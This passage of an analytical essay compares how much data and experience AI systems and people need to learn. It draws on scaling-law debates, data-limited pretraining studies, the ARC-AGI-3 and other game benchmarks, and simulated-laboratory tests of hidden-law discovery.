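The derivation assumes that the developer starts from the best split of the compute budget between model size and data, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers train smaller models for longer because small models are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) puts some of these models at 2,000 tokens per parameter. From that starting point, the corrected formula gives a saving of about 180 times, which is still far short of 100,000. The saving is this large mainly because such a small model gains little from most of its data.

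The formula is also least reliable for anything resembling a brain, which has nearly 500,000 synapses for every word a person meets while growing up. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five training runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because their losses were much higher than the formula predicts. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens with ordinary methods, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. So current methods might not deliver even a sevenfold saving. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. The derivation supports him for present training methods, but it doesn't show how much data a different method would need or how hard such a method would be to find.

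### Whether the gap is mostly an artefact

Knoche argues that most of the gap disappears because many comparisons set an adult with years of experience against a network that starts with random parameters. A teenager who learns to drive already understands roads, objects and other people's intentions. People depend heavily on such knowledge. When Dubey and colleagues disguised the ladders, spikes and other familiar objects in a video game, people became far slower at it.

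For self-driving cars, Knoche attributes much of the remaining gap to hardware. The computer in a current Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters stored at four bits each. The brain has thousands of times as many synapses. The scaling law gives this explanation some support, because increasing a network's size saves the most data when the network is small and has trained on a lot of data.

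His mileage figures also allow a check on Patel's driving comparison. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles while supervising its driving system. At 30 miles an hour, that is 330 million hours, or about 3,600 times the waking hours of a 16-year-old, which is within Patel's range. At the same speed, Waymo's 200 million driverless miles come to only about 70 times the 16-year-old's waking hours. But Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and neither company necessarily needed every mile it collected.

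Byrnes agreed that comparing 30 hours of driving lessons with a car company's data is unfair. He said his argument was instead that nobody can take a general learning algorithm, train it on the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, add 30 hours of driving, and get a car that drives as well as a person. If such an algorithm existed, he argued, somebody would have used it, because that would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

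Knoche replied that the resulting system might be too big for a car. He gave a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, but it would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current computer. He also conceded that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. This narrows their disagreement, because Byrnes had argued only that no existing algorithm can do what the brain does with the same data.

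Knoche and Byrnes disagree more about how much computation the missing ideas would require. Knoche thinks developers will improve sample efficiency mostly by using more computation. His clearest example is Dreamer 4, a system that learned to simulate the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play and then practised inside its own simulation. It learned to collect diamonds, which takes thousands of decisions in sequence, without playing the real game during training. Earlier systems had used 100 times as much data and done worse. Byrnes has guessed that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, whereas Knoche expects this to take at least a thousand times more computation.

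Byrnes does not think such methods answer the original question. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, played about 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 of them to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how such systems learn. A person who replays a memory or imagines a chess game also takes in nothing new while doing so, so mental practice uses up part of a lifetime's data instead of adding to it.

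This objection matters less in a laboratory, where an experiment that an AI replays a million times in simulation still counts as one sample.

### Training with as little text as a child gets

Knoche also argues that developers have had little reason to use less data, because adding more text has been cheaper than developing better methods. Several groups have now limited their training data on purpose to see how much less they can use.

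The simplest method is to train on the same text more than once. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared repeated text with fresh text across models of different sizes. In a second pass, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after four or five passes in shorter training runs and about ten in the longest. When repeated tokens average half value, five passes over a text are equivalent to one pass over three times as much fresh text, and ten passes to one over five and a half times as much. Repetition eventually does harm, and for a fixed amount of text, it does so after fewer passes in larger models. With a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with two billion.

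Kim and colleagues asked in 2025 what a developer could achieve with unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens, close to Patel's estimate for a childhood. They trained on the same text repeatedly, penalized large parameters up to 30 times more strongly than usual, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models (an ensemble). Extrapolating from their results, they estimated that an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models would do as well as the ordinary method with 5.17 times the data. Some of the benefit was available at a practical size, since a single model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement.

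The largest measured gain in sample efficiency comes from qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). An ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens. The group achieved this tenfold reduction in data within a few weeks, which supports Knoche's view that few people had tried.

Other researchers use one language model to rewrite the training text for another. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), a model produced 32 new versions of each web page, and training on these along with the originals reduced the need for original text by a factor of 1.48. Joining related versions into long documents raised that factor to 1.64, and inserting explanations between parts of the original raised it to 1.80. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound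 Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained the rewriting model to focus on what the new model had not yet learned. Their method was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much fresh text as plain repetition was.

These savings exclude the data used to train the rewriting models. The megadocs experiments used Llama 3.1 for rewriting, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and some information from that data may have passed into the rewritten text. The researchers argue that this does not explain all of their gains, but they did not train a rewriting model from scratch on the limited text, so a strict count would have to include the 15 trillion tokens.

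The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, comes closest to training models on the amount of language a child receives. Entrants train on at most 10 million or 100 million words. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the standard rules allow ten passes over the text and set no limit on computing power. The main test of grammar, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores about 50 per cent.

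Progress on this test has been slow. Edman and Fraser, who won the 10-million-word track in 2025, report in *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025) that their model scored 71.4 per cent, against 70.4 for the organisers' baseline. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, it scored 51.0 against 50.0, barely better than guessing. They also doubted the contest's scoring, since a model whose training had accidentally gone wrong scored higher overall than any they had planned. The organisers kept the 2024 winner as a baseline for the main tracks in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026).

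In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) conclude from several years of this work that models with child-sized training sets generally do not reach human level on tests of syntax. They add that the contest is easier for models than it appears, because ten passes over 100 million words amount to a billion words of exposure, while a child hears each sentence once. The organisers had defended repetition on the grounds that people go on learning from remembered language, but Bazin and colleagues found no justification for this in the organisers' papers. Making the training data more realistic, by using speech to children or presenting simple sentences before complex ones, did not consistently improve results.

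The measured savings range from about 1.5 to 10 times, and they can't simply be multiplied together, because several work by getting more from the same repeated text. Even a tenfold saving is small next to Patel's factor of 100,000. But most of these experiments used models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and nobody has yet trained a model on a childhood's worth of text with as much compute as a leading model gets.

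### Adding one more skill

To a scientist, how quickly an assistant learns the next task matters more than how much the assistant has already read. If pretraining merely makes up for what people get from evolution and childhood, a finished model should be able to learn new skills with as little training as an educated adult. Patel says it cannot, because even after pretraining an AI needs 100 professors to learn another programming language, and an educated person does not.

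Patel's evidence is the market for expert data. Companies such as Mercor and Surge advertise for people to convert old documents into polished Word files, write realistic legal filings and draft market research. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write worked examples and marking schemes and explain their reasoning. Reinforcement learning can then have the model attempt a textbook problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might try it once or twice.

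*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes the same process from the point of view of Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for AI. Each task takes one engineer about a week and corrects a single observed failure in a leading model. Reed takes this as a sign that developers are adding abilities one at a time, and that practice in one area does not carry over well to others.

Knoche's evidence suggests the opposite. A leading model can often learn an unfamiliar notation from a single example. It can use a new programming tool after reading the documentation once, and it adopts the conventions of a company's code within a session. This is called in-context learning, and for tasks like these the model needs about as many examples as a competent programmer, or fewer.

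Both sets of observations can be true, because they concern different ways of learning. In-context learning works best when the new task recombines things the model already knows, and the model loses what it learned when the context is cleared. Developers pay for expert data when they want a lasting change in the parameters, often for tasks where examples in the context were not enough. They also buy more data than a model needs to reach ordinary competence, because a company that sells a model to millions of people wants it to handle rare cases reliably and will keep buying examples for as long as they improve the product. Patel cites no experiment in which a model and a person learned the same skill from the same material.

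In 2025, Kim and colleagues used their methods of repetition and ensembling to add mathematical ability to an existing model. With 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, they got a better result than the usual method did with all 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold saving in data. Most of the data in the usual method was therefore unnecessary. But 4 billion tokens is about 3 billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need 200,000 hours to read them, or about a century of full-time work. When a model has to store a new skill in its parameters, it still seems to need far more material than a person does.

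That material doesn't exist for many tasks. Reed observes that programmers have made a vast amount of their actual work public as code, while most other occupations have left only descriptions and advice. He gives the example of the board game Dominion, which Anthropic's model Claude can write about convincingly but doesn't play well. He argues that even an enormous improvement in sample efficiency is useless without relevant data to learn from. That is true until someone starts collecting the data, and a more efficient learner would then need less of it.

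## Controlled tests: people and machines learning the same unfamiliar game

A game that nobody has played before is a fairer test of learning than driving or programming, because everyone starts with the same task and researchers can count each player's experience exactly. Researchers can give a person and an AI system the same screen and controls, explain nothing, and count the moves each needs to win, treating each move as one sample. The count doesn't include what the players learned earlier, whether in childhood or from trillions of tokens of text, but researchers can alter the game to find out how much that earlier learning helps.

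### What people already know

For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a browser game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a hostile pink creature, picks up a key and reaches a door. They told players nothing about the goal. They then redrew the game in several ways, without changing its structure or shortest solution, and recruited 120 new players for each version.

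Players finished the original game in 1.8 minutes on average and died about three times. When plain coloured blocks replaced the ladders, key, door and dangers, the average rose to 4.3 minutes. Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of the pink creature, raised it to 6.1 minutes. Players took 7.7 minutes when decoy blocks covered the platforms, so that nothing stood out as an object. In a version that hid all these cues, players averaged 20 minutes and 40 deaths. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Players had at most 30 minutes, so the average probably understates the difficulty.

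Much of a person's speed at a new game therefore comes from knowledge acquired long before. The most general knowledge helped the most. Players did worse when they could no longer rely on the ideas that distinct objects are worth reaching and that similar-looking things behave alike than when they could not recognise a key or a ladder.

The researchers also compared people with a learning program that began with no knowledge of the world. It could not manage the full game, so they used a smaller one. People needed about 3,000 keyboard inputs when they could recognise the objects and 6,500 when they could not. The program needed about 4 million in both cases. Disguising the objects cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold, but most of it remained unexplained. However, the players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a figure and that games have goals. When Dubey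 and colleagues made a version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish it themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

### Practising inside a learned model

A program without such knowledge can partly make up for it by learning more from each move. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported one of the best results of this approach in *EfficientZero V2*. They tested their program on 26 Atari console games and allowed it 100,000 decisions in each, or about two hours of play.

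The program practises mostly in a model of the game that it learns as it plays. One neural network compresses the screen into a list of numbers, called a state. A second takes a state and a possible action and predicts the next state and the points scored. A third picks out promising actions, and a fourth estimates how many points will follow from a state. Before each real move, the program tries out sequences of actions in this model and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. It then trains the third and fourth networks to match what the search found, which improves the next search. It also searches again from old recorded moves with its improved model, so it can learn from the same move many times.

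This only works if the predictions are good. Wang and colleagues derived a limit on the error in the program's estimates, and this limit grows with the learned model's errors. Early in training, when the model is still poor, the program therefore relies more on points it has actually scored.

On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, the program's mean was 2.43 and its median 1.29. The median is the better guide, because five games, led by Breakout and Demon Attack, account for most of the mean. The program did worse than the human player in 11 of the 26 games. It scored 100 points in Private Eye, where the human scored 69,571, and 1,974 in Seaquest, where the human scored 42,055. It scored 0 in Freeway, where a player earns a point only by getting a chicken all the way across a busy road. A person guesses at once that the chicken is supposed to cross, but a program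 that never gets it across has no success to learn from.

### ARC-AGI-3

Language models start with a great deal of knowledge, but until recently it helped them little in unfamiliar games. *AI GameStore* (February 2026) compared leading models with people on 100 games. In the games where the models made any progress, they typically achieved 10 to 30 per cent of the median person's score.

The following month, the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released a test designed to measure this weakness. Its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 original games, 110 of which remain private. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player has up to five keys and an undo key, and can sometimes select a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and nothing happens until the player acts. Following Chollet's view of a fair test, the designers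 assumed only a basic understanding of objects, geometry, physics and agents with goals. They left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and avoided resemblances to existing games.

The foundation tried out candidate games on 486 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. About ten people attempted each game once, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

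The scoring penalises extra actions heavily. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI system takes a actions, the score for that level is

(h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

A system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline to complete a level scores 25 per cent for it. Testers stop the system at five times the baseline, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4 per cent. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, and the total for a game cannot exceed 100 per cent.

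Every leading model at first scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 per cent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20 and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10. Scores this low mean that the models finished hardly any levels beyond the easiest. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100 per cent for humans and 0.26 per cent for frontier AI.

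The gap closed within six months. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent two weeks later, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one test set-up and 99.9 per cent in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the second set-up, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. On average it used 51.7 per cent fewer. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out the rules of a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to keep their lead in action efficiency even after AI systems could finish the games.

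Other developers soon caught up. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. Smaller and cheaper models still scored much lower. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4 per cent, but Claude Haiku 5.5, released nine days later, scored 2.8, and Grok 4.7 scored 10.1.

### Why the set-up changed the score

A language model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the game and passes its moves back. The foundation's Standard harness is the same for all models. After each action, it discards the model's private reasoning and carries forward only the notes in the model's reply. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the reasoning and summarises the record when it gets too long.

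OpenAI had drawn attention to the difference in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its staff noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every move, because it could see its past actions and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

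The effect on Astra was even larger. In the Standard harness, its score rose from 17.5 per cent at the low reasoning setting to 62.7 per cent at the maximum. In the Provider Adapter harness, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting, even with reasoning effort set to "none". On the runs it solved in both harnesses, it also used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended its standard method by arguing that comparisons between models are fair only if no developer gets special settings. This is a good reason to use the Standard harness for ranking models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, even though the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the improvement was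 from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

The Provider Adapter harness seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human testers remembered why they had made their last move, just as a scientist remembers the reason for an experiment while waiting for the result. The foundation also tried Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate tools for finding a route, fighting and predicting the guards' patrols. The human testers had no such tools, or even a scratch pad, so that trial is better evidence of what an AI can do with tools than of who learns faster.

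### What the scores leave out

The foundation counts only actions that affect the game, so Astra could reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. Its 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus bonuses. In *AI GameStore*, many earlier models took at least 20 minutes, while people finished in two minutes or less. Leaving thinking time uncounted still makes sense for a scientist whose experiments each take a week, because an extra hour of thought adds little time compared with another experiment.

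A more serious limitation is that the games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. One trial is enough to show what an action does. Researchers in a laboratory have to repeat experiments to separate an effect from chance, because a cell culture can die for reasons unrelated to the drug being tested. Each game also has a fixed goal and a solution that people have already found, whereas a scientist may be looking for something that does not exist. ARC Prize acknowledges that the test doesn't capture the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

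The foundation also changed the human baseline after launch. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline had been the second-best player on each level, and that one lucky choice by that player could make the baseline unreasonably hard to match. In April the foundation switched to the median player and raised the maximum score for a level from 1 to 1.15. It estimated that the two changes together moved scores by about half a percentage point, but models finished almost nothing at the time, so the estimate doesn't show how much the changes helped Astra. Still, a system that uses half as many actions as the median player would probably have scored well under the old rule too.

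The median covers only people who finished the level, so it sets a higher standard than a median of everyone who tried. In the 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. The launch statement gave humans a score of 100 per cent, which meant that every game had been finished by at least one person. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games under the same formula.

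Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. The technical paper argues that developers had, deliberately or not, trained models on large numbers of puzzles like those in the foundation's two earlier tests. It cites as evidence that Gemini 3 used those tests' colour numbering when nobody had mentioned it. A developer could likewise generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3. The foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, which reduces the benefit of such practice but can't eliminate it.

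### New games and better players

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on this with a separate set of games and a tougher human standard. It has 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Each player gets five or ten attempts at a game, depending on its difficulty, and can use what earlier attempts revealed. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, with rewards offered for the highest scores.

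On a scale where 100 is a reference score at or near the best possible, the students' best attempts averaged 43.6. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's agent software, Claude Code, averaged 81.8. The top student in each game averaged 84.3, but this figure combines different winners from different games, each picked afterwards from more than 20 people, so any one student may not have come close to that average. The model's figure is an average over three independent runs. When the researchers averaged all attempts instead of taking the best, the model led the same top students by 62.3 to 53.5.

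Newer models might do better still. In OpenCode, a general-purpose harness, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 80.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 76.2, compared with 74.5 for Opus 5. Opus 5 scored seven points higher in its developer's own software, but Li and colleagues did not test either of the newer models in its developer's software.

The records of play also show that agents can rule out options too early, a weakness that would matter in research. In a game about combining gems, one agent based on Opus 5 fused jade with opal and got worthless slag. It then wrote itself a rule against all fusions of that kind, including ones it had never tried, and its score stopped improving. In games that stay the same from one attempt to the next, the best students varied their actions more than agents based on Opus 5. After a setback, the students reached a new personal best on the next attempt 33 per cent of the time,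 compared with 22 per cent for the agents. These agents used older methods of storing experience, and Opus 5 scored much better in Claude Code, so the difference may not hold for the strongest systems.

The students showed a different weakness in a game that asks players to test an unfamiliar machine and predict its outputs. The two top-scoring students ran dozens of tests in their first two attempts and almost none by the end. An agent running Opus 5 wrote a program to search for the machine's rules, checked whether more than one set of rules would fit the results, and scored 100 in its last two attempts.

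### How a data-hungry system can learn a game quickly

Even if an AI system needs perhaps 100,000 times as much text as a person, it can still learn a new game in fewer moves, because most of the learning happens before the game begins. If a game could follow any of a million equally likely sets of rules, a player would need about 20 yes-or-no results to identify the right one, but only four if earlier experience had narrowed the plausible sets to 16.

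People rely on earlier learning in the same way. In Dubey and colleagues' experiment with disguised ladders and keys, people became about eleven times slower at a simple game when they couldn't use what they knew about how things look. This result counts against the sharp contrast in the ARC-AGI-3 paper, which says that AI reasoning is tied to what a model knows, while human reasoning is not limited by knowledge of a domain.

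Some evidence suggests that the learning itself is also similar. Botos and Kumar (2026), in *Reason to Play*, compared several kinds of AI system with people who learned new video games in a brain scanner. Language models trained to reason explored the games most like people did. They also predicted brain activity about ten times better than systems that learned by trial and error alone. The match came mainly from how the models represented the current state of the game rather than from their planning, so it is weaker evidence that they plan as people do.

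In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra kept compact notes in a notation it invented as it played, recording where objects were, what each control did and which actions should come next. It could then plan from these notes without using up moves on trial and error. The Atari program similarly practised in its learned model, but it needed thousands of moves to train its networks, while Astra could write down a rule after a few observations.

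The choice of moves matters too. In *Language and Experience* (2025), people and a program each had ten lives per game to learn ten new games. The program explicitly calculated which actions would be most informative. It solved all ten games, and the median person solved nine. In a game that required testing combinations of objects, a quarter of the people did so systematically and performed about as well as the program, while 40 per cent mostly failed.

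Earlier learning can also mislead people. Dubey and colleagues made another game, with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space around them. People assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

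## Simulated laboratories: finding a hidden law on a fixed budget of experiments

The games in ARC-AGI-3 test how quickly a player can work out fixed rules by acting, but they have no measurement error and little resemblance to any science. Simulated laboratories are more like real science. A computer program contains a law that the AI cannot see, such as the formula for the speed of a chemical reaction. The AI chooses the conditions for each experiment, and the program calculates the result, often adding random error. After a limited number of experiments, the AI submits its own version of the law. Researchers then test it under conditions the AI never tried, because many wrong formulas will fit any small set of measurements. The researchers know the right answer and can run thousands of investigations cheaply, which no physical laboratory allows.

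### One investigation, step by step

*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes a task set in a small artificial ecosystem. The AI can record two populations over time, choose their starting sizes, change the nutrient supply, add a sudden pulse to one population or hold a population fixed. Each type of experiment uses up a set amount of a 243-unit budget. The AI is told that some of the recorded signals may be uninformative, but it is not given the equations.

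In the hidden law, the populations affect each other only through unseen resources. Each lives on its own resource, which the other uses up. Adding a pulse to one population helps reveal this, because the other slows only as its resource runs down, whereas direct competition would slow it at once. The AI can also spend part of its budget on an assay, which gives the exact value of one hidden quantity at one moment. Asking for a hidden quantity that doesn't exist returns nothing, so the AI can find out how many hidden quantities there are.

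The AI writes each candidate law as a short program, and a standard routine finds the coefficients that best fit the data so far. GPT-6 Astra used assays to establish that there were two hidden resources, then compared one-resource and two-resource laws as it collected more data. The hidden tests included starting sizes and interventions that it could not have tried in its own experiments, and runs ten times the usual length. Its final law's error was 9.1 per cent of the system's own variation, just inside the 10 per cent limit.

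The law was still partly wrong, because it mixed up which population depletes which resource. Of the 230 laws that passed the hidden tests across the benchmark, 224 contained different terms from the true law and 25 had the wrong number of hidden quantities. Some of these differences are harmless, since two formulas can describe the same behaviour. But passing shows only that a law predicts well, and a biologist who wants to know which resource to protect also needs the correct mechanism.

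DeepSeek v4.1 Flash failed an ecology task in an instructive way. Its last revision cut the error on its eight experiments by 76 per cent, while the error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. At the lowest nutrient supply, the revised law for the second population, b, was

db/dt = −0.427b + 0.441b².

The two terms cancel when b = 0.427/0.441, or about 0.97. Under this law, the population shrinks below that size and grows without limit above it. None of DeepSeek's experiments at low supply had reached 0.97, so its data did not contradict the law. One hidden test started both populations at about 7.3, and the predicted population exploded. Ji and colleagues conclude that agents should test a candidate law under conditions where it could fail, rather than those they used to fit it.

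### Choosing experiments where theories disagree

Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, built a system around that habit. An example from chemistry shows why it saves experiments. Suppose a chemist has two theories of how an enzyme's speed depends on the concentration C of the substance it acts on. In the first, the speed levels off at high concentrations. In the second, too much of the substance slows the enzyme down. With convenient units, the two laws might be

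C/(1 + C) and C/(1 + C + C²/10).

At a concentration of C = 0.1, the two candidate laws give speeds of 0.0909 and 0.0908, which few instruments could tell apart. At C = 10 they give 0.91 and 0.48, so one measurement there would do more to distinguish the laws than fifty at C = 0.1.

LLM-AutoSciLab looks for such conditions automatically. A small language model generates many possible laws, and a larger one condenses them into a leading hypothesis and some rivals, and suggests a range of conditions to explore. The system fits the candidates to the existing data and runs the experiment on which their predictions differ most. After each result, it refits the leading law to random resamples of the data. If these fits differ, it keeps choosing experiments that distinguish between the competing laws. Once the fits agree, it chooses experiments that help estimate the law's coefficients precisely.

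Kabra and colleagues tested the system on three sets of tasks. NewtonBench contains 108 altered versions of 12 laws of physics, so a model cannot succeed by recalling the textbook formula. The other two sets cover 57 enzyme reactions and 45 small gene networks. Using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the system recovered the correct form of the law in 67.6 per cent of NewtonBench tasks and 35.1 per cent of enzyme tasks. It recovered 31.1 per cent of the gene networks completely. On its own, GPT-4o-mini recovered 6.5 per cent of the NewtonBench laws and none of the enzyme laws. PySR, a program that searches for formulas to fit a fixed set of data, matched the numbers in 74.5 per cent of NewtonBench tasks but found the right form in only 24.1 per cent.

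The researchers also estimated how many experiments the other methods would need to match LLM-AutoSciLab. On NewtonBench, where it used 20 experiments, the others would need 2.2 to 2.9 times as many. On the enzyme tasks, where it used 60, the best methods without a language model would need at least 2.3 times as many. A plain language model would need 6.0 times as many, or 5.2 times if it could write code.

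These ratios, from the paper's appendix, are rough. According to the main text, the ratios for the strongest competitors on NewtonBench are 2.6 to 3.1, yet the second-best method could not catch up there even with five times the experiments. The ratio evidently depends on how success is measured.

The method that needs fewer experiments may still be slower, as with the biologist's plate of 96 doses. LLM-AutoSciLab chooses its experiments one at a time, so 20 experiments take 20 rounds. The formula-fitting programs needed 43 to 52 experiments on NewtonBench, but a program such as PySR works from a fixed set of data, so a laboratory with enough equipment could run all of its experiments in one round.

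### Bayesian experiment design

Disagreement alone is an imperfect guide, because two theories may disagree strongly when neither is likely to be true. Bayesian experiment design, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956, takes this into account. The investigator gives each theory a probability and picks the experiment that should reduce the uncertainty most. The expected gain from an experiment x is

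gain(x) = H(now) − average H(after x),

where H is the investigator's uncertainty in bits, and the average covers every possible result in proportion to its probability. If the two enzyme theories are equally likely, H is one bit. The experiment at low concentration gains almost nothing, and the one at high concentration gains nearly the whole bit. If one theory already had a probability of 99 per cent, H would be only 0.08 bits, and even the best experiment could gain no more than that.

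*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) combines this method with a language model that only proposes laws. Statistical software fits the laws, calculates their probabilities and chooses the next experiment, using the disagreement between the laws' predictions, weighted by probability, as a shortcut for the full formula. The probabilities penalise complexity. After n experiments, each extra coefficient divides a law's weight by about √n, so after 25 experiments a law with one more coefficient must make the data about five times as probable to have the same weight as the simpler law. When even the best law predicts poorly, the software prompts the language model for new ones.

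On the enzyme tasks, the Model Discovery Agent began with three preset measurements and chose 22 more. It made smaller errors under new conditions than LLM-AutoSciLab did with the same number of experiments, and Murphy calls it substantially more sample-efficient. Both systems used GPT-5.6 Luna, so the difference did not come from a stronger language model. The comparison covers 115 of the 171 attempted runs, because Murphy included only those in which LLM-AutoSciLab produced a law that could be scored at every budget. Excluding the other runs may have made LLM-AutoSciLab's results look better.

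Some of the advantage came from prior knowledge. The Model Discovery Agent starts with nine standard enzyme mechanisms, and many of the tasks use those mechanisms or combinations of them. In one such combination, its error after 15 experiments was 0.033, below the pass mark of 0.05, while LLM-AutoSciLab's was 0.750. But in another task, the reaction speed rose as a power of the concentration without levelling off. The Model Discovery Agent chose a standard law that does level off, and its error was 0.115, against 0.018 for LLM-AutoSciLab.

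Murphy also used simulated patients with diabetes. The system saw two six-hour sessions for each patient and chose four more, varying the size and timing of meals and insulin doses. It then predicted the patient's blood sugar under new conditions better than the alternatives, including a language model that received the same data and predicted the answers directly. Well-chosen experiments therefore explain only part of the result, and writing down an explicit law and fitting it also helped.

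Calculating information gain seems to help with real data too. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand et al., 2026) used published experiments on cancer cells and human genetics. An AI had to judge a hypothesis, such as whether a drug makes a gene more active in a certain type of cell, by choosing which of 16 related results to reveal. The first result supplied an average of 0.155 bits when software chose it by calculating the expected gain, at most 0.062 when a leading model chose it, and 0.023 when it was chosen at random.

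That 2.5-fold advantage probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers used their own model, Ibis0, both to guide the choices and to measure the information gained. Judged by belief in the correct answer, the method needed 30 to 40 per cent fewer experiments than random choice and did only slightly better than Claude Opus 5. Even the best first choice removed less than a sixth of a bit of uncertainty, so these published results were far less decisive than the enzyme measurement at high concentration.

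### Why investigations fail

An AI can fail in a simulated laboratory because it never thinks of the right law, runs the wrong experiments, or misreads the results. The Unsatz benchmark can partly separate these causes. It has 80 tasks from 20 domains, including mechanics, chemistry, ecology and networks. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of them and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. Seven other models solved 17 to 24 each. On the 64 tasks without built-in randomness, Astra solved 39, while nine older statistical and neural methods together solved 14.

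Ji and colleagues reanalysed all 490 failed investigations. They gave the fitting routine the data each AI had collected and the true form of the law, so it only had to find the coefficients. In 268 cases, or 55 per cent, the resulting law passed the hidden tests, so the AI had enough data but lacked the right hypothesis. In another 180, the law passed only if the routine started from the correct coefficients, so the data were adequate in principle but extracting the answer would have been hard. In the remaining 42, or 9 per cent, the experiments did not determine the law.

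Ji and colleagues got a similar result when they swapped data between models on tasks that Astra had solved and another model had failed. When they fitted Astra's form of the law to the failing model's data, it passed in 193 of 210 cases, while the failing model's form, fitted to Astra's data, passed in 11 of 197.

The budgets in Unsatz are generous, so this result doesn't show that choosing experiments hardly matters. Each budget is two and a half to four times what a set of experiments known to be sufficient would use, and randomly chosen experiments were enough in 27 of 40 non-random tasks. Kabra and colleagues allowed only 20 experiments on NewtonBench, and their system did much worse without its rule for choosing them. Choosing experiments well matters most when experiments are scarce, as they usually are in a laboratory.

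The models found the right variables more easily than they found how those variables act. On 18 tasks with hidden quantities, the nine models bought assays in 122 of 162 investigations, and 69 final laws had the correct number of hidden quantities, but only 19 investigations succeeded. When Ji and colleagues let four of the models record every hidden quantity directly, successes rose from 8 to 17 out of 72.

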